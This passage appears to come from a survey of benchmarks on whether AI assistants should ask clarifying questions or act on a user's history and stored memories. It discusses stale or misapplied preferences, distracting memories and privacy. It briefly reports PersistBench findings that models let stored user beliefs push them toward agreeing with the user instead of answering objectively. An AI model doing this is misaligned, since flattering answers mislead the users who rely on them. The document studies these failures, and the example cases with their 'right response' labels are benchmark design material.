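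Ning and colleagues report that people and the model judge agreed on about 96% of the criteria for completing tasks. That agreement is about whether the agent got a detail right, so it doesn't show whether independent reviewers would agree that the detail could be inferred. Yoon and colleagues checked part of this for MPT by having nineteen annotators judge which settings expressed a preference about cost or party size, with 90% and 97% agreement. The annotators didn't judge whether a particular user's history was strong enough to act on.

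Benchmark designers could check whether a missing detail can be inferred by showing several people the request and exactly the context the agent can see, then having each person either fill in the value or say they would ask. If nine out of ten gave the same value, the detail would be a good candidate for the inferable label. If they split evenly, the benchmark could accept either a question or the likeliest value, or report the item separately.

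The reviewers would also need to know the consequences of a mistake. Five earlier dinners for two may be enough evidence to book a table that Jordan can change later, but they aren't enough to buy two non-refundable tickets.

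## When the available context misleads

CAPA and iPrefBench use clear, consistent histories, so neither is a good test of whether an assistant trusts its history too readily. In real use, the context may be out of date, come from a different part of the user's life, or concern something else. It may also be so long that the assistant misses the relevant part.

The table shows how each problem could lead an assistant to choose z-scores for the "normalize" request when the user wants min-max scaling.

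| Problem | What the assistant has | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stale preference | Forty sessions with z-scores, then a switch to min-max last week | It follows the older, more frequent choice |
| Preference from the wrong setting | A preference for z-scores in the user's research | This column is for a dashboard at work, where the user wants values from 0 to 1 |
| Irrelevant memory | A note about the Z-score from the user's bone scan | It takes a shared word as evidence |
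| Lost evidence | A long history with one message asking for min-max in this project | Its search returns other sessions about scaling |

With no history, the assistant would have asked a clarifying question. In each of these cases, the context raises the assistant's estimate of $p$ without making its guess more likely to be right.

Even a small share of misleading histories can make trusting them a bad policy. Suppose that a guess based on a sound history is right 95% of the time, a guess based on a misleading one is always wrong, and a share $f$ of histories mislead. With the earlier costs, acting on the history loses an average of

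$$10f + 0.5(1-f)$$

minutes, compared with 1 minute for a question. Acting is better only if $f$ is below about 5%. If a wrong guess wastes 2 minutes instead of 10, the limit rises to 47%.

Going back to stripped prompts wouldn't help, because they can't show whether a model makes such mistakes. A benchmark that restores only clear, current and relevant context has the same limitation, and will make assistants look safer than they are.

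### Preferences that change or apply in one setting

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the first two problems with MemPABench, which simulates a personal assistant that handles both work and private errands. They based its four users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, but changed the names and places so models couldn't rely on what they knew about the shows.

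Each user has preferences about 14 aspects of the assistant's behavior, such as its tone and how much it may do without approval. In 18 of the 56 combinations of user and aspect, the preference differs between work and personal life. One aspect is how the assistant should handle missing information. A user may want it to fill the gaps with sensible defaults, ask for everything at once, or ask one question at a time. Whether the assistant should ask about an unclear request can therefore depend on the user.

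Each user has 99 sessions over four simulated months. In 94 of them, the assistant does a task and the user reacts to its behavior. In the other five, something goes wrong and the user changes a preference. For example, one user liked the assistant to handle several topics together. After it dealt with three personal errands in one reply and a cheap flight stayed unbooked, the user told it to work on one item at a time from then on.

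In short test sessions, the assistant must then choose how to behave without being told. Li, Chen and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four kinds of memory. *File memory* condenses old sessions into a document that the assistant reads in full. The other three retrieve up to ten items that resemble the user's current message. The table gives percentages averaged across the models.

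| Memory | Right choice | Right both at work and in personal life | Right both before and after a change | Preference carried into the wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 | 6.9 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 | 4.6 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| File memory | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 | 26.9 |

Choosing at random would be correct 45.2% of the time, so retrieval-based memory barely improved on the models' default behavior. File memory added 9.6 points. When the prompt stated the user's preference outright, the models chose correctly 99% of the time.

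The figures for both settings cover only the 18 combinations in which work and personal preferences differ. They are low partly because an assistant that always behaves the same way can't be right in both settings. Such an assistant also can't be right both before and after a change.

File memory more than doubled the score for changes, but assistants that used it were also over four times as likely to carry a preference into the wrong setting. The user who wanted one errand at a time in personal life still wanted several topics handled together at work. File memory recorded the personal rule under a general heading, and three of the four models then followed it at work in every trial. The fall from 21.8% to 14.4% could be due to chance, but the rise in carried-over preferences is too large to be explained that way.

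The score for changes doesn't show whether an assistant kept using the old preference or never learned it. *PACMI* (2026) comes closer to separating these errors. Its judging rules cover whether the answer is right, whether it treats an outdated memory as current, and whether it corrects an outdated assumption in the request. An assistant may still use an old memory to answer a question about the past, such as "Which scaling did I use in March?" *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly checks whether an assistant follows a newer preference over an older one.

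An assistant can also be too quick to update its record of a user's preferences. *STALE* (2026), a 400-item benchmark of whether agents know when a memory is no longer valid, warns that incorrect updates may override preferences that still hold. If someone who normally uses z-scores requests min-max for a single chart, their preference may or may not have changed, so the next unclear request might warrant a clarifying question, even after months of consistent history.

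Models may also ask too few questions even when the context tells them that the user wants questions. When the prompt in MemPABench told models to ask for missing details, they mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions. The two settings that require questions were among the five that models carried out worst. When models correctly chose one of these five, they followed it well in only 60% of cases, compared with 95% for the other settings.

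### Memories that should not affect the answer

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 500 items, each with one request and 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. In 200 items, some memories come from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, the memories include beliefs or traits that might lead a model to agree with the user instead of answering objectively. The last 100 contain useful memories, so that a model can't do well by ignoring memory.

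In one item, the user's friend has become distant and said, "I just need some space to figure things out." The memories include a former partner who used the same words when ending the relationship. Models treated the friend's remark as similarly final, although nothing connected the two people. In another item, a user looking for documentaries about deep-sea exploration received unnecessary warnings about their fear of deep water.

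An assistant might also rely on a memory instead of asking a clarifying question. For the earlier request "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", it might use a memory that the user loves gardening and suggest garden tools without asking what the mother likes. PersistBench doesn't count clarifying questions, so it can't show how often this happens.

Pulipaka and colleagues built the items with a search procedure favoring combinations of memory and request that caused failures. For the first two groups, they tested the best candidates on further models, and then people removed unnatural ones. Each model answered these items three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure.

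The median failure rate was 53% for unrelated memories and 97.8% for beliefs and traits. Counting only one answer per item lowers the medians to about 28% and 87%. Failure rates on unrelated memories ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B.

Because the search selected for failures, these rates don't estimate how often users encounter the problem. The model judge was also rather strict about unrelated memories. In a sample of 52 answers, a person disagreed with about a third of the failures it flagged. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since human rankings of eight of them largely matched the automatic rankings.

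Pulipaka and colleagues also swapped memories between items at random. On a subset of the items, failure rates for unrelated memories fell from 4–60% to 2–20%, depending on the model. For beliefs and traits, they fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. Most failures therefore depended on which memories were in the prompt, not just on whether it contained any.

Filtering memories by their similarity to the request reduced these failures but also removed useful information. With the strictest filter, average failures on unrelated memories fell from 50% to zero, but failures on useful memories rose from 20% to 97%, because the assistant was left with almost a stripped prompt. Both effects were smaller when another language model selected the memories. Failures on unrelated memories fell from 50% to 31%, and failures on useful ones rose from 19% to 27%.

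### Relevant evidence in a long history

Adding more history can bury the evidence that an assistant needs. Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, used 180 multiple-choice questions from PersonaMem-v2, a synthetic benchmark of long conversations. Each question gives the user's current request and four responses, one of which fits a preference revealed earlier. Two models chose a response after seeing different parts of the history:

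| Context | Approximate share of the history | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Full history | 100% | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Sentences found by search | 1% | 37.2% | 46.7% |
| Sentences found by search | 5% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Summary | 5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Annotated evidence | 1% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

Sentences making up about 5% of the history worked roughly as well as the full history. The annotated evidence, about 1% of the text, beat the full history by 15.6 points with both models.

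The benchmark's annotations identified that 1%, and a deployed assistant wouldn't have them. When a search chose the 1% instead, the models did worse than with the full history. Even the 5% selection included the annotated evidence for only 61% of questions. Besides removing distractions, the annotated passage may help by showing the model which preference the question is about.

The results come from one run on 180 synthetic questions. Hayashi and Shin didn't set a margin in advance for calling two scores equivalent, so "matched" means the differences were small and not statistically significant. They also told the models to guess when the context was inconclusive, so the study can't show whether better evidence would improve their decisions about whether to ask.

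Shortening the history caused a particular problem when the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference. On these 30 questions, the assistant scored 16.7 points lower with search than with the full history, and 33.3 points lower with summaries. The shortened version could keep the preference but omit the request to forget it, making it out of date even when the full history was not.

In a similar case from MemPABench, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All four memory systems stored the objection, but only file memory gave it to the assistant at the next relevant decision. Simple retrieval returned the reminder without the complaint, so the unwanted behavior looked like a precedent. In a sample of test sessions, the three retrieval-based systems supplied an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 prompts, compared with 60 of 111 for file memory. A search based on the current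 request tends to find earlier tasks about the same subject, but a complaint about the assistant's behavior may come from an unrelated task.

A clarification benchmark that uses retrieval should therefore save what the system retrieved, so that testers can tell missing evidence from unused evidence.

### Cases a benchmark should include

A benchmark can test for these failures by pairing similar requests with different histories. Four versions of "normalize this column" would cover the main cases:

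| Context | History | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves the request | Z-scores in every earlier session on this project | Use z-scores without asking |
| Leaves it open | Z-scores half the time and min-max the other half, with no pattern | Ask |
| Conflicts with it | Always z-scores, but the user now writes "normalize this column to between 0 and 1" | Use min-max without asking |
| Has expired | Always z-scores, then "That was for the old client, so forget it" | Ask |

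The scaling method can be inferred in the first case, but in the second and fourth it can be learned only by asking the user. In the third, the request itself settles the matter. The fourth case would also need no question if the user had named a new method when dropping the old one. These answers assume the costs given earlier.

Of the four cases, an assistant that always asks gets two right, and one that always follows the most common past choice gets only the first right. But an assistant that ignores the history gets the other three right, for a score of 75%. Benchmark designers should report each kind of case separately, or include enough requests that context can resolve so that an assistant can't score well by ignoring it.

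A version with another user's history would help to show what a model is using, as in CAPA's control and PersistBench's memory swap. Marking a model wrong for trusting a history would be unfair when nothing indicates that it belongs to someone else. The test should instead check whether the answer changes, as in the earlier check that edits a detail in a file. The other user should have worked on similar data but always chosen min-max, since a random swap would also change the subject, as it did with the news articles. A model that relies on the history should then switch from z-scores to min-max.

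A separate test could clearly label the history as a colleague's, for example in a shared workspace. The assistant then shouldn't assume that the colleague's preference applies unless the team shares a convention.

### Private histories and synthetic ones

Real histories would contain all these cases, but they raise the privacy problem mentioned earlier. Removing sensitive details to protect the user can turn an item back into a stripped prompt, because those details often determine what the request means. Emails and chats also contain messages from other people, who may not have agreed to take part. Testing several commercial models means sending the history to several companies, and once researchers publish it, they can't reliably withdraw it.

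Hayashi and Shin ran no experiments on real users' data. They argue that sensitive preferences require explicit consent and a way to delete them from the stored history itself. *STALE* also uses synthetic scenarios, which people reviewed. It warns that better memory updating could be misused to build lasting profiles of users or infer sensitive facts about them.

Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic memories like theirs may lack the ambiguity and disorder of a real history, and their items contain only ten memories on average.

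In MemPABench, each change of preference follows a visible mishap, after which the user states the new rule. The simulated users must also respond whenever the assistant shows the behavior being tested. Real people often put up with minor annoyances or gradually change their habits without mentioning it, so the simulation may give memory systems more evidence than they would get from real users. On the other hand, the simulated users can't state a preference until the assistant's behavior prompts them, whereas a real user can type "always ask before sending" on the first day.

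Researchers could make synthetic histories more realistic without publishing anyone's messages. With volunteers' consent, a program on their devices could measure how often preferences change, how often memories conflict, and how far back the relevant evidence lies. Designers could then build synthetic histories with the same patterns. Running open-weight models on a small set of real histories, without the histories leaving the volunteers' devices, would help check whether results from synthetic histories also hold for real ones.
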